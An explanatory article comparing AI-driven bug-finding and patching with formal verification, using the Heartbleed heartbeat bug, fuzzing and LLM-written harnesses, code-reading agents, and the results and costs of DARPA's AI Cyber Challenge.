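# Automated bug-finding and patching as an alternative to formally verified software

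## What do bug-finding, patching and proof each establish about a program?

Automated bug-finding and patching uses software, now mostly AI models that run as agents, to search existing programs for defects and write the repairs. Formal verification, an older and stricter practice, means writing down precisely what a program must or must not do and then proving, with a computer checking every step, that the program complies. Both address undiscovered flaws in software. Banks, hospitals and phone networks run on code that people wrote by hand over decades, much of it open source, and that code is full of such flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, had reported 5,087 security flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629 of those flaws.

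People can remove such flaws one at a time, move the software to a programming language in which whole classes of flaw cannot occur, or prove that flaws of a stated kind are absent. These remedies differ enormously in cost, and most arguments about them are about cost. But they also establish quite different things about the program, and it is hard to judge what a remedy is worth without knowing what it establishes.

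A bug is any defect that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner did not allow. In its glossary, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a *weakness*, which is a defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behaviour, from a *vulnerability*, which is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A patch is a code change meant to remove a defect. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no patch for it exists.

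### A message with a false length

One real bug, small enough to follow byte by byte, involves the "heartbeat" messages that computers send over an encrypted connection to check that the other end is still there. The receiver copies the message's content into a reply. *RFC 6520*, the 2012 internet standard for this exchange, specifies that a message has one byte for its type, two bytes in which the sender states the length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding, in that order. If the stated length is too large, the receiver must silently discard the message.

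Here n is the stated length and L is the true length of the whole message. If the content is "hello" and the stated length is correct, n = 5 and L = 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24. The parser, which splits incoming data into its fields, copies n bytes into the reply, starting where the content starts. If the sender changes only n, to 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes, the message still has only 21 bytes after the length field. A parser that copies n bytes without checking n against L takes the other 65,514 from whatever is next in memory and sends them to the sender.

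OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, shipped this parser. The remote request supplied the length and no code checked it, as GitHub's *Use of a version of OpenSSL with Heartbleed* explains. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* describes the flaw as a chain. A missing check lets an inconsistent value through, and that value gives the copy the wrong size. The copy then runs past the end of its data, and each attempt can leak up to 64 kilobytes of possibly sensitive memory. Strictly, only the missing check is the bug, and the later steps are its consequences.

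A test that sends the honest message finds nothing, because the reply is correct. The message with n = 65,535 triggers the flaw, but a test may not detect it. OpenSSL is written in C, and according to the Rust manual that Brown University hosts, the result of such a read in C is undefined, so the program may return whatever bytes are there and keep running. A test that only looks for a crash can therefore pass while the program leaks secrets. To catch such errors, testers use a sanitizer, a set of checks compiled into the program that stop it and report as soon as it makes a given kind of error, such as reading outside a buffer. With a sanitizer in place, the message with n = 65,535 becomes what security engineers call a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrably triggers a flaw. This is a test case, not a mathematical proof, but it is conclusive evidence that the bug exists, and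 anyone can run it again.

A slightly overstated length is harder to catch. With n = 10, the parser copies "hello" plus five bytes of the sender's own padding. The sanitizer reports nothing because the parser never reads outside the message, yet the standard calls for no reply. This is a bug but hardly a vulnerability. It is a small example of a logic bug, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic focused one of its searches for zero-days on memory corruption because crashes and sanitizers make those flaws comparatively easy to confirm.

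The main change in the patch is a check before copying: the parser adds up 1 + 2 + n + 16 and drops the message if the sum exceeds L. In a copy of the repaired code hosted by the standards body ETSI, each such check takes about a line, with a comment that the program discards the message. When the tester sends n = 65,535 again, they get no reply.

That second test shows little more than that this input no longer triggers the flaw. A patch that dropped only messages with n above 1,000 would pass it and still leak nearly a kilobyte at a time. A patch that dropped every message, including valid ones, would also pass. Even a correct patch protects only the code it is applied to. NIST locates the missing check in two source files, so fixing only one would have left the other vulnerable.

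A different language would have changed the outcome even if nobody had found the bug. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use, and Rust is the best-known recent language to offer it for this sort of software. A Rust program that tries to read an element past the end of a data structure stops at run time, so it doesn't leak the secrets. But the bug remains, and an attacker may now be able to halt the server by sending one short message that, under the standard, the server should silently discard. The guarantee also doesn't cover every form of the leak. If a programmer reuses one large buffer for incoming messages and copies n bytes out of it, the program is allowed to read the whole buffer, so nothing stops it and the reply can contain leftovers from somebody else's message.

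### What a million passing tests leave open

Suppose the tester now sends the patched parser a million varied messages and it handles every one correctly. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the now-standard point that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. His example was a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but it had to be right on all of them because nobody could say in advance which ones would come up.

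The problem is worse in security, because an attacker chooses the inputs. If a randomly drawn message triggers a failure with probability q, a million independent draws all pass with probability (1 − q)^1,000,000, which is about 5% when q is three in a million. A million passes is therefore decent evidence that fewer than about three messages in a million fail, provided that future messages come from the same source as the test messages. An attacker's messages don't come from that source, and an attacker who knows the one failing input among trillions can send exactly that input.

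Dijkstra's slogan has exceptions, as he knew. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists several. A tester can try every input if there are few enough, or can divide the inputs into classes, prove that the program treats all members of a class alike, and test one from each. The heartbeat parser shows how the second method works. A 24-byte message can have 2^192 different contents, far too many to try, but whether the copy stays inside the message depends only on n and L. There are 65,536 values of n and, under the protocol's size limit, 16,384 of L, which makes roughly a billion pairs, few enough for a computer to test. The tester relies on a reading of the code to ignore the rest of the message, though, and this part of the argument, which covers the untested inputs, is already a proof. If the reading missed a line that treated messages starting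 with a particular byte differently, the billion tests could all pass even though some untested messages still triggered the bug.

Dijkstra drew the same conclusion, that one has to look inside the mechanism. In a lecture from the same period, *On the reliability of programs*, he considered a proposal for "automatic test case generators" and doubted that they would help. His doubt is still justified for establishing correctness, but he was wrong about finding bugs. Fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, finds a great many.

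### What a proof covers

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a specification on every input the proof covers. For the heartbeat parser, a modest specification would be:

*For every message, whatever its true length L and stated length n, the parser reads no byte outside the message.*

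The proof has two cases. If 19 + n is greater than L, the patched parser returns before it copies anything. Otherwise, n is at most L − 19. Counting positions from 0, the content starts at position 3, so the copy reads no further than position n + 2, which is at most L − 17 and therefore inside the message. This argument covers every pair of n and L without running the program.

This argument has a gap that a proof checker would catch. A one-byte message has no length field, so the parser would read past the end of the message when it read n. The real patch has a second comparison that drops anything shorter than 19 bytes before the parser looks at n, and the theorem holds only with that comparison in place. Proof attempts often turn up bugs this way, but they can also raise false alarms. In the newsletter essay's example, the prover caught a real out-of-bounds read, then reported an error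 about an empty list that could never occur, until the programmer supplied a hint. Provers tend to err by reporting bugs that don't exist, whereas tests err by missing real ones.

The theorem's value depends on its wording. A parser that discards every message satisfies the specification above. To exclude both that parser and the harmless bug with n = 10, the specification must also require that the reply contain exactly the n bytes of content if 19 + n is at most L, and that there be no reply otherwise. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a purer example of a true theorem with no value. A language model had to formalize the wrong inference "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). It made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible and anything follows from it, including 51.

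The proof is also about a model of the program, which can differ from the program that runs. The argument above treats 19 + n as ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the program stores that sum in 16 bits, where numbers wrap round to zero after 65,535. Then for n = 65,535 the sum is 65,554, which wraps to 18. Since 18 is less than L, the check passes and the parser leaks just as it did before the patch, even though the proof is valid for the model.

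A proof's trusted base is everything it takes for granted: the specification, the model of the hardware and language, the proof checker, and any other software the program needs to run. The checker is rarely a concern. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it is a small amount of verified code that rejects invalid proofs however they were produced, so an AI model can produce nonsense and just has to try again. As the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains, one always has to trust something, but verification radically reduces how much.

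### New code with a proof, or a proof about old code

"Verified software" can mean either of two things. A verified rewrite is a new implementation, written together with its proof, that replaces existing code. A proof about existing code establishes a property of the program already in use, without replacing it.

lean-zip is a verified rewrite of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip and found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent did find two length-field bugs elsewhere. The unverified archive reader took a size from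 the file's header and requested that much memory, so a 156-byte file could crash the program. Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every Lean program, computed the size of a buffer as 24 + n. When n was near the largest number the machine can hold, the sum overflowed to a small number, and the program got a tiny buffer for an enormous read.

The theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor has produced. An attacker will send other files, and for those, protection against memory errors has to come from the language or from other theorems.

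Developers who rewrite a program can choose a language with an exact mathematical meaning and shape the code to suit the proof, but people then have to switch to the new program. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that OpenSSL implements, took ten years to develop and has seen limited use. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, applications built for OpenSSL would need rewriting because the two libraries give programs different functions to call.

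Proving properties of existing code does not require anyone to switch software. But that code was written without proofs in mind, often in C, whose standard leaves some behaviour undefined. If it has a bug of the kind the theorem rules out, the theorem is false, so the bug has to be patched first. Until recently, this took too much labour for nearly all software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported security proofs for the compiled code of 123 existing libraries. The proofs cover only certain entry points and, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes, only inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled machine.

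### Two answers

Heuristic hardening here means finding and fixing individual flaws, with no guarantee about those that remain. One view is that guarantees become less urgent once AI makes this hardening cheap. According to Kleppmann, hardly anyone has bothered with proofs so far because, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. Kleppmann expects AI to change this by making proofs cheap, but cheap patching weakens the case for proofs by lowering the cost of the bugs. Hardening is also useful from the first day. The newsletter essay argues that a little testing may find a real bug, while a little verification does not achieve much.

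The opposing view is that patching only buys time. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate the proofs, security need no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability. Galois works on formal verification, so it has a stake in the answer. Dijkstra's arithmetic lends the view some support. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N. With 10,000 components and p = 0.999, the chance of a flawless program is about 0.005%. Halving the rate of faulty components would take a great deal of patching, and would raise the chance to about 0.7%.

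Defenders of patching can reply that a program doesn't need to be flawless, as long as finding the next exploitable flaw costs an attacker more than the flaw is worth. Whether patching achieves that depends on how many flaws remain, how often the patches are correct, and whether attackers with the same tools find the remaining flaws before the maintainers do.

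## How do automated systems find bugs?

Maintainers and attackers can search for flaws with the same tools. Fuzzing, the oldest of these still in wide use, requires no understanding of the program because the computer just tries a vast number of inputs. Since 2023, language models have increasingly taken over the work of setting up fuzzers, and AI agents now also search for bugs by reading the code, as a human auditor would. With any of these tools, the searcher needs some sign that the program has gone wrong, but many serious bugs don't produce one.

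### Fuzzing step by step

A fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds. For the heartbeat parser, one seed could be the 24-byte message that contains "hello" and its correct length, 5. The fuzzer copies a seed and randomly changes the copy by flipping a bit, deleting some bytes, or splicing in a piece of another input. It then runs the program on the result and repeats the process, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

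Flipping random bits is enough to find the bug in the unpatched heartbeat parser. The message has 192 bits, 16 of which hold the stated length. Flipping any one of the upper 11 of those 16 raises the stated length to at least 37, and the parser then reads past the end of the message, so about one random bit flip in 17 triggers the bug.

Most bugs are hard to reach with random inputs. Suppose a program rejects every file that doesn't start with four particular bytes. A random guess at those bytes succeeds about once in 4.3 billion (256^4) attempts. Coverage-guided fuzzing improves the odds by measuring which code each input runs. The compiler adds instructions that record every jump from one block of code to the next, called an edge. If an input reaches a new edge, the fuzzer keeps that input as a new seed. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte opens a new edge,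 so the fuzzer can keep partial successes and needs only around 256 guesses per byte, or about a thousand in all.

If the program compares all four bytes at once, a fuzzer has no partial match to build on. Some fuzzers therefore record the values that the program compares. Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") is a more general remedy. It runs the program on an actual input and records each branch condition as a formula in the input bytes. A solver then looks for an input that follows the same path up to some branch and goes the other way there. This gets past checks that random changes would almost never satisfy, but it is slow, and the number of paths can double with every branch. The US defence research agency DARPA concluded its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between fully automatic systems, in 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues report in *SoK* (2026) that only one of the seven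 finalists used concolic execution.

A fuzzer can run a line of code many times without trying the values that make it fail. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by 4,312 minus a number that the client supplies, so it fails only if that number is exactly 4,312. All other values cover the same edges, so nothing steers the fuzzer towards 4,312. Fuzzers also rely on small inputs and short runs for speed, which makes them miss some flaws. One in the XML library libxml2 needed an input of more than two gigabytes. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, whereas fuzzers typically limit each run to a few milliseconds.

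A fuzzer on its own detects only crashes and hangs, but sanitizers make other errors visible. AddressSanitizer, the most common, places forbidden gaps around each buffer and stops the program when it touches one. Each sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error. One planted bug in the DARPA contest was an integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer does not detect. Several teams had included the sanitizer that does, but according to Zhang and colleagues only one team handled the bug correctly.

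### Code without a harness

A fuzzer can feed inputs directly to a standalone program, but a library runs only when another program calls it. Someone therefore has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one entry point of the library. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what a harness must do: turn raw bytes into the arguments the library expects, call the functions in a meaningful order, handle errors without crashing, and release memory before the next run. A poorly designed harness can hide bugs. For example, if a heartbeat harness put every message into one large buffer, the sanitizer would miss the leak because it would treat the leftover bytes as memory the parser may read.

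OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, runs such harnesses continuously and for free for open-source projects. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service combines three fuzzers (libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz) with sanitizers and tests code in C, C++, Rust, Go, Python, Java and JavaScript. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. GitHub puts the number of projects at more than 1,300.

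OSS-Fuzz can only test code that a project's harnesses call, however long it runs. In 2023, SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that the service covered only around 30% of a project's code on average. OpenSSL has 139 harnesses, while GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had two and about 19% coverage after seven years in OSS-Fuzz. In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer. Poppler had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage, but a colleague of that researcher still built a working attack on Ubuntu's document viewer, which uses Poppler. The attack went through a library for an old scanning format, which the viewer installs by default but the OSS-Fuzz build leaves out. Some enrolled projects don't compile on the service, so it isn't fuzzing them at all, and their developers may not have noticed.

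### Language models that write harnesses

Writing a harness by hand requires learning how the library works, which is why so much code has no harness. In August 2023 Google began using language models to write them. The model receives the relevant function definitions, types and existing tests, and drafts a harness. The system compiles the draft and returns any error messages to the model, which revises the code until it builds. A short run then exposes gross mistakes, such as a harness that crashes on every input, and the model fixes those too. After a longer run, the model triages the crashes, examining each one to determine its cause.

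In November 2024, Google (2024) reported that this process had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The new harnesses exposed 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL. Google thought the OpenSSL bug had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have found it. The Hacker News (2024) described it as a medium-severity bug that writes outside a buffer. Another vulnerability was in a cJSON library function that already had a human-written harness, which is further evidence that covered code is not necessarily well tested.

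The 26 vulnerabilities were few compared with the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had reported by then, but they mattered because hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing had missed them. The true number may have been higher, since people still had to review the crashes. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (Hasnain, 2024) quotes Google as saying that its results probably contained more vulnerabilities.

Review takes so much work because a harness that misuses the library can also make it crash, and the sanitizer's report looks the same as it would for a real bug. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) traces many false crashes to harnesses that call an internal function before the library is in the state the function requires. In earlier work that Sheng and colleagues cite, up to 94% of reported crashes were false. When Sheng and colleagues approached the maintainers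 of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-written harnesses, 58% never replied and 10% refused. The main worry was more false reports.

QuartetFuzz, a system built by Sheng and colleagues, tries to break each harness before fuzzing with it. An agent rereads the harness's code, picks the rules it most likely violates, and writes inputs to expose the violations. Of the 42 bugs QuartetFuzz reported, maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two. Sheng and colleagues also audited 586 harnesses already running in OSS-Fuzz and found 53 defects, of which maintainers have confirmed 45. Repairing the defects uncovered a bug more than 25 years old in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old cipher. The code could read past the end of a buffer, but fuzzing had missed this because the harness was faulty.

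By 2026 the whole cycle could run with little supervision. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's national computer emergency team, describes a research system that fuzzes in rounds and gives more time to harnesses that keep reaching new code. If a harness stalls, a language model rewrites it using its coverage history and any build errors. After a crash, the system checks whether the error trace is new. The model then classifies each new crash as a fault in the library or the harness, and the system groups crashes with a common cause and drafts a report. Early runs found vulnerabilities in the web firewall ModSecurity and Oracle's VirtualBox. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), preparing a new target used to take weeks and now takes a day or less, for attackers as well as defenders.

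Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has also attached AI-written patches to eligible reports of memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, and for now Google's engineers review each patch first (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). Kilian and Ingram put the service's false-positive rate near zero. They call scanning by AI agents alone noisy and, for most projects, too expensive to run continuously. The near-zero rate depends on sound harnesses, though, and maintainers who spoke to Sheng and colleagues had seen faulty ones produce false positives.

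### Agents that read the code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues point out in *Direction for Detection* that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is free of vulnerabilities. Practical tools therefore approximate. Older tools match known patterns and miss the same mistake written differently. A language model can recognise such variations, but it can also describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. The usual remedy is to have the model produce an input meant to trigger the flaw, then run the program on that input. This removes most false alarms and provides a test for the eventual patch.

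Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, published an unusually detailed design, AFuzz, which starts from bugs that developers have already fixed. They tried it mainly on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. One of its finds shows the four stages:

1. An agent reads the report and patch for an old bug and works out the mechanism. In this case, one of V8's compilers stored a count in 16 bits, so any count above 65,535 wrapped round, much as the sum did in the faulty heartbeat check.
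2. Another agent searches the rest of V8 for places that might rest on the same assumption, and states a hypothesis for each. It noticed that a different compiler, with quite different code, also kept such a count in 16 bits. A check existed, but only in the version that developers use for debugging.
3. A third agent works out which inputs would reach that code, writes a test and runs it, and revises the test if nothing happens. Here a count of 66,000 wrapped to 464, and the compiler could then access memory outside its data.
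4. A validator runs the test again and rejects it if the evidence is bad, for instance if the failure occurs only with a protection switched off.

A fuzzer that started from the old bug's test would probably have missed the new bug, because the test was written in JavaScript and triggering the new bug required WebAssembly, another language that browsers run.

In about a month, AFuzz worked through roughly 750 old bugs and found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates. Four earned rewards totalling $35,000. Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, on V8 for 72 hours, and it found nothing. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, since Google runs Fuzzilli on V8 continuously and has already found the easy bugs. The four-stage division may not matter much, because a single agent that organised its own work did about as well.

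*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. Google's Project Zero team counted the bugs that Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent, reported in V8 from April to September 2026, while both were checking newly added code.

| Reports in V8, April–September 2026 | Fuzzilli (fuzzer) | Big Sleep (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
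| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Which method does better varies from row to row, so a raw count of AI bug reports is close to meaningless. Only 25% of the vulnerabilities were found by both the agent and the fuzzer. That figure is probably too low, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the overlap at roughly 60%. Even at 60%, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends using both. He could not say which costs less per bug. V8 is also a demanding test for an agent because it has a fuzzer made specially for it, which few programs do. Agents may have a larger advantage where the fuzzing is poor, or where inputs must follow a complicated grammar or use a particular encoding. Zhang and colleagues identify handling such inputs as a strength of language models. Chains of transformations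 were harder. No finalist in the DARPA contest found the flaws that lay behind several cryptographic steps, where the models' small errors added up.

Much of the work is checking whether the possible bugs that the agents report are real. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

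### Bugs that do not crash

Automated tools can recognize a crash as a failure without knowing what the program is meant to do. The same is true of a sanitizer report, as long as the harness is sound. But a login check can admit the wrong person without crashing or misusing memory. A fuzzer could get in with a billion different passwords and record every run as a success, unless someone had stated who should get in. Testers call whatever distinguishes right results from wrong ones an *oracle*, and nobody has written one down for most of what software does.

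An agent can partly make up for this by guessing what the programmer intended. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* presents an agent that looks for such flaws in web software by first working out what each component is for and who may use it. The agent found a faulty login check in the chat platform Rocket.Chat. According to a summary on daily.dev, the check started a password comparison but did not wait for the result. In JavaScript, such a comparison immediately returns a placeholder for the result, and the placeholder counts as "true". No sanitizer detects this error, but anyone who knows what a login check is for can recognize it.

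What a program is meant to do is not always clear from its code. If an accounting program lets a regional manager open another region's invoices, the programmer may have forgotten a check, or the company may have wanted it that way. An agent that reports every such case will raise many false alarms, and a test run can't settle them, because it only confirms that the manager can open the invoices. The GitHub agent found more than 80 vulnerabilities in over 40 code repositories, but daily.dev gives its "high-severity true positive rate" as only about 21%.

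Some software comes with an oracle, a way to tell whether its output is correct. JavaScript has a written standard, so Park and Yun could accept a wrong value as evidence of a bug even without a crash. Their list includes a rounding function that gave wrong answers on two types of processor. Arithmetic is even easier to check, because a harness can compute the same result in two ways and compare them. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found an error in how OpenSSL carried digits in its arithmetic. Developers can also write assertions, which are conditions in the code that must hold whenever the program reaches them, and a fuzzer will treat a violated assertion as a crash.

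For the login check, a suitable assertion would be that no session opens unless the password matches the stored one. With that assertion in place, an ordinary fuzzer would have caught the Rocket.Chat bug on its first wrong password. But the assertion is a specification, and a proof would have to start from the same statement, so someone still has to decide what the program should do even if searching for bugs takes less effort.

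## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

A cyber reasoning system finds and patches software vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA ran its first contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's targets as simplified compiled programs on a contrived computer, where the systems also attacked each other's software.

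The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects in C and Java and gave the teams language models. After a semifinal among 42 entrants, DARPA (2024) sent seven teams to the final with $2 million each. The final is unusually good evidence because the organisers planted most of the flaws and could count how many of those the teams missed. In ordinary software, nobody knows how many flaws a search has missed.

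### The rules

The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, with no human help allowed. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers adapted 24 projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, into 48 scored tasks. In 16 of these, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it had six hours to find flaws that a code change had introduced or exposed.

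A flaw counted only if an input could make the program crash through one of the supplied harnesses, so the contest excluded bugs that don't cause a crash, such as faulty login checks. Under the published rules (AIxCC, 2025), an input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems also received warnings from static analysis, some of them false, and earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a warning was real. They earned a bonus for linking the input, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw.

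Points for inputs, patches and judgements fell over time because they were multiplied by 0.5 + t/(2T), where T is the length of the window and t is the time left. Suppose a system has six hours, triggers a flaw after an hour and a half and patches it after three hours. It earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points for the input and 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 for the patch. Linking the two correctly adds half their combined points, about 3.1, while a wrong link loses points.

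The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of accurate submissions. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32%. Few maintainers would be so forgiving of reports that were wrong half the time. Even under this mild penalty, Theori, a security company, lost about 16 points because only 44% of its submissions were accurate. That dropped it from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

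A patch had to build, pass the project's functional tests and stop every known input that triggered the flaw, including inputs from rival teams and the organisers. A team could therefore use its own inputs to defeat a competitor's patch, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out. This is a much harder test than rerunning one input. Still, some patches for the contest's flaws passed every automatic check, and human reviewers later rejected them.

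### How many flaws did the systems find?

Andrew Carney, the programme's manager, reported at the prize ceremony in August 2025 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) that the seven systems together had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, the number that Zhang and colleagues also use, and the percentages to 86% found and 68% patched.

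The main text of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) wrongly gives the 68% patch rate as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 that were planted, but 80% of the 54 that the systems found. The editor's note on the same page gives the correct base.

The systems' improvement between the two rounds seems to have come mostly from finding more flaws. In the semifinal of August 2024, they found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15, which was 25% of all the flaws but 68% of those found. In the final, they found 86% of the flaws and patched 80% of those they found. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different projects and flaws.

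The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11, all in Java. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, with patches for 12. According to OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, a security firm that checked the findings before reporting them to maintainers confirmed 27 issues. The later counts are probably higher because the checking continued after the ceremony, and some of the "issues" may not be vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained, so the percentage found can't be calculated.

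### What $152 paid for

DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) reports a cost of $152 "per successful task". Carney's slides define a success as any one flaw-triggering input, patch, judgement of a warning or linked report. A system that found a flaw, patched it and linked the two had already scored three successes, so $152 is not the cost of fixing a flaw.

Even on that definition, $152 per success looks too low. The teams spent about $359,000 in the final, which at that rate would mean about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 submissions from all seven teams, correct and incorrect, excluding duplicates. DARPA probably counted the duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw, and these alone could account for half the successes.

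Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw. This is too high as an estimate for a single user, because seven systems were searching the same code and often found the same flaws. The spending of individual teams is a better guide:

| Team | Flaws triggered | Points from patches | Final score | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 171.0 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
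| Trail of Bits | 28 | 100.9 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | 101.6 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 68.8 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 54.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 14.2 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 4.9 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The flaw counts come from Kim and colleagues, and the scores and spending from Zhang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues compare each count with the 70 planted flaws, but the counts seem to include real flaws too, since the fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, says that six of its 28 were zero-days. By these figures, Theori spent about $900 per flaw triggered, Trail of Bits $1,400 and Team Atlanta $2,400. No single system came close to the combined total.

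These figures cover only the running costs of the final. They exclude the $14 million that DARPA gave the finalists for development, the teams' labour and the credits they used while building their systems. They also exclude the work of preparing the harnesses, checking the real flaws afterwards and reporting them to maintainers. DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a bounty normally pays for a whole vulnerability report.

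### Three designs

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined as many different methods as it could. Several bug-finders ran in parallel and exchanged promising inputs, so one could build on another's partial success. Eight patching agents worked in different ways, and the system stopped as soon as any of them produced a patch that passed its checks. This approach uses a lot of computing power but protects against the weaknesses of any one method. The team planned for about 1,500 processor cores on each whole-codebase task and 3,000 on each code change.

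Trail of Bits, a New York security company, built a system called Buttercup that divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. To produce a patch, one agent identified the root cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the code and a fourth studied any failure and advised on the next attempt. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones would work if each step was small enough. Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19 of them, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

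Theori gave language models the leading role and kept fuzzing as a backup. As Theori (2025) describes, its system started with a flood of suspected bugs from a conventional static analyser and from models that read the code. About 99.9% of the analyser's reports were false, so the filter was crucial:

1. A model gave each report a quick score for how likely it was to be real, at about $0.001 per report.
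2. An agent investigated the top 20% more carefully, at about $0.50 each.
3. Other agents tried to write an input that triggered each surviving bug. They worked from a small program that turned meaningful values, such as a username, into the format the harness expected.
4. Patching agents worked at the same time, and the system retested their patches whenever a new triggering input appeared.

For 10,000 reports, the first two steps would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating every report. The fuzzers also received the agents' inputs and sometimes crashed the program before the agents did.

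### Reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to breakdowns in several systems rather than to the design of Team Atlanta's ensemble. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases. The most likely trigger was Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each when compiled, or nearly a terabyte in total, and could fill a system's disks. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

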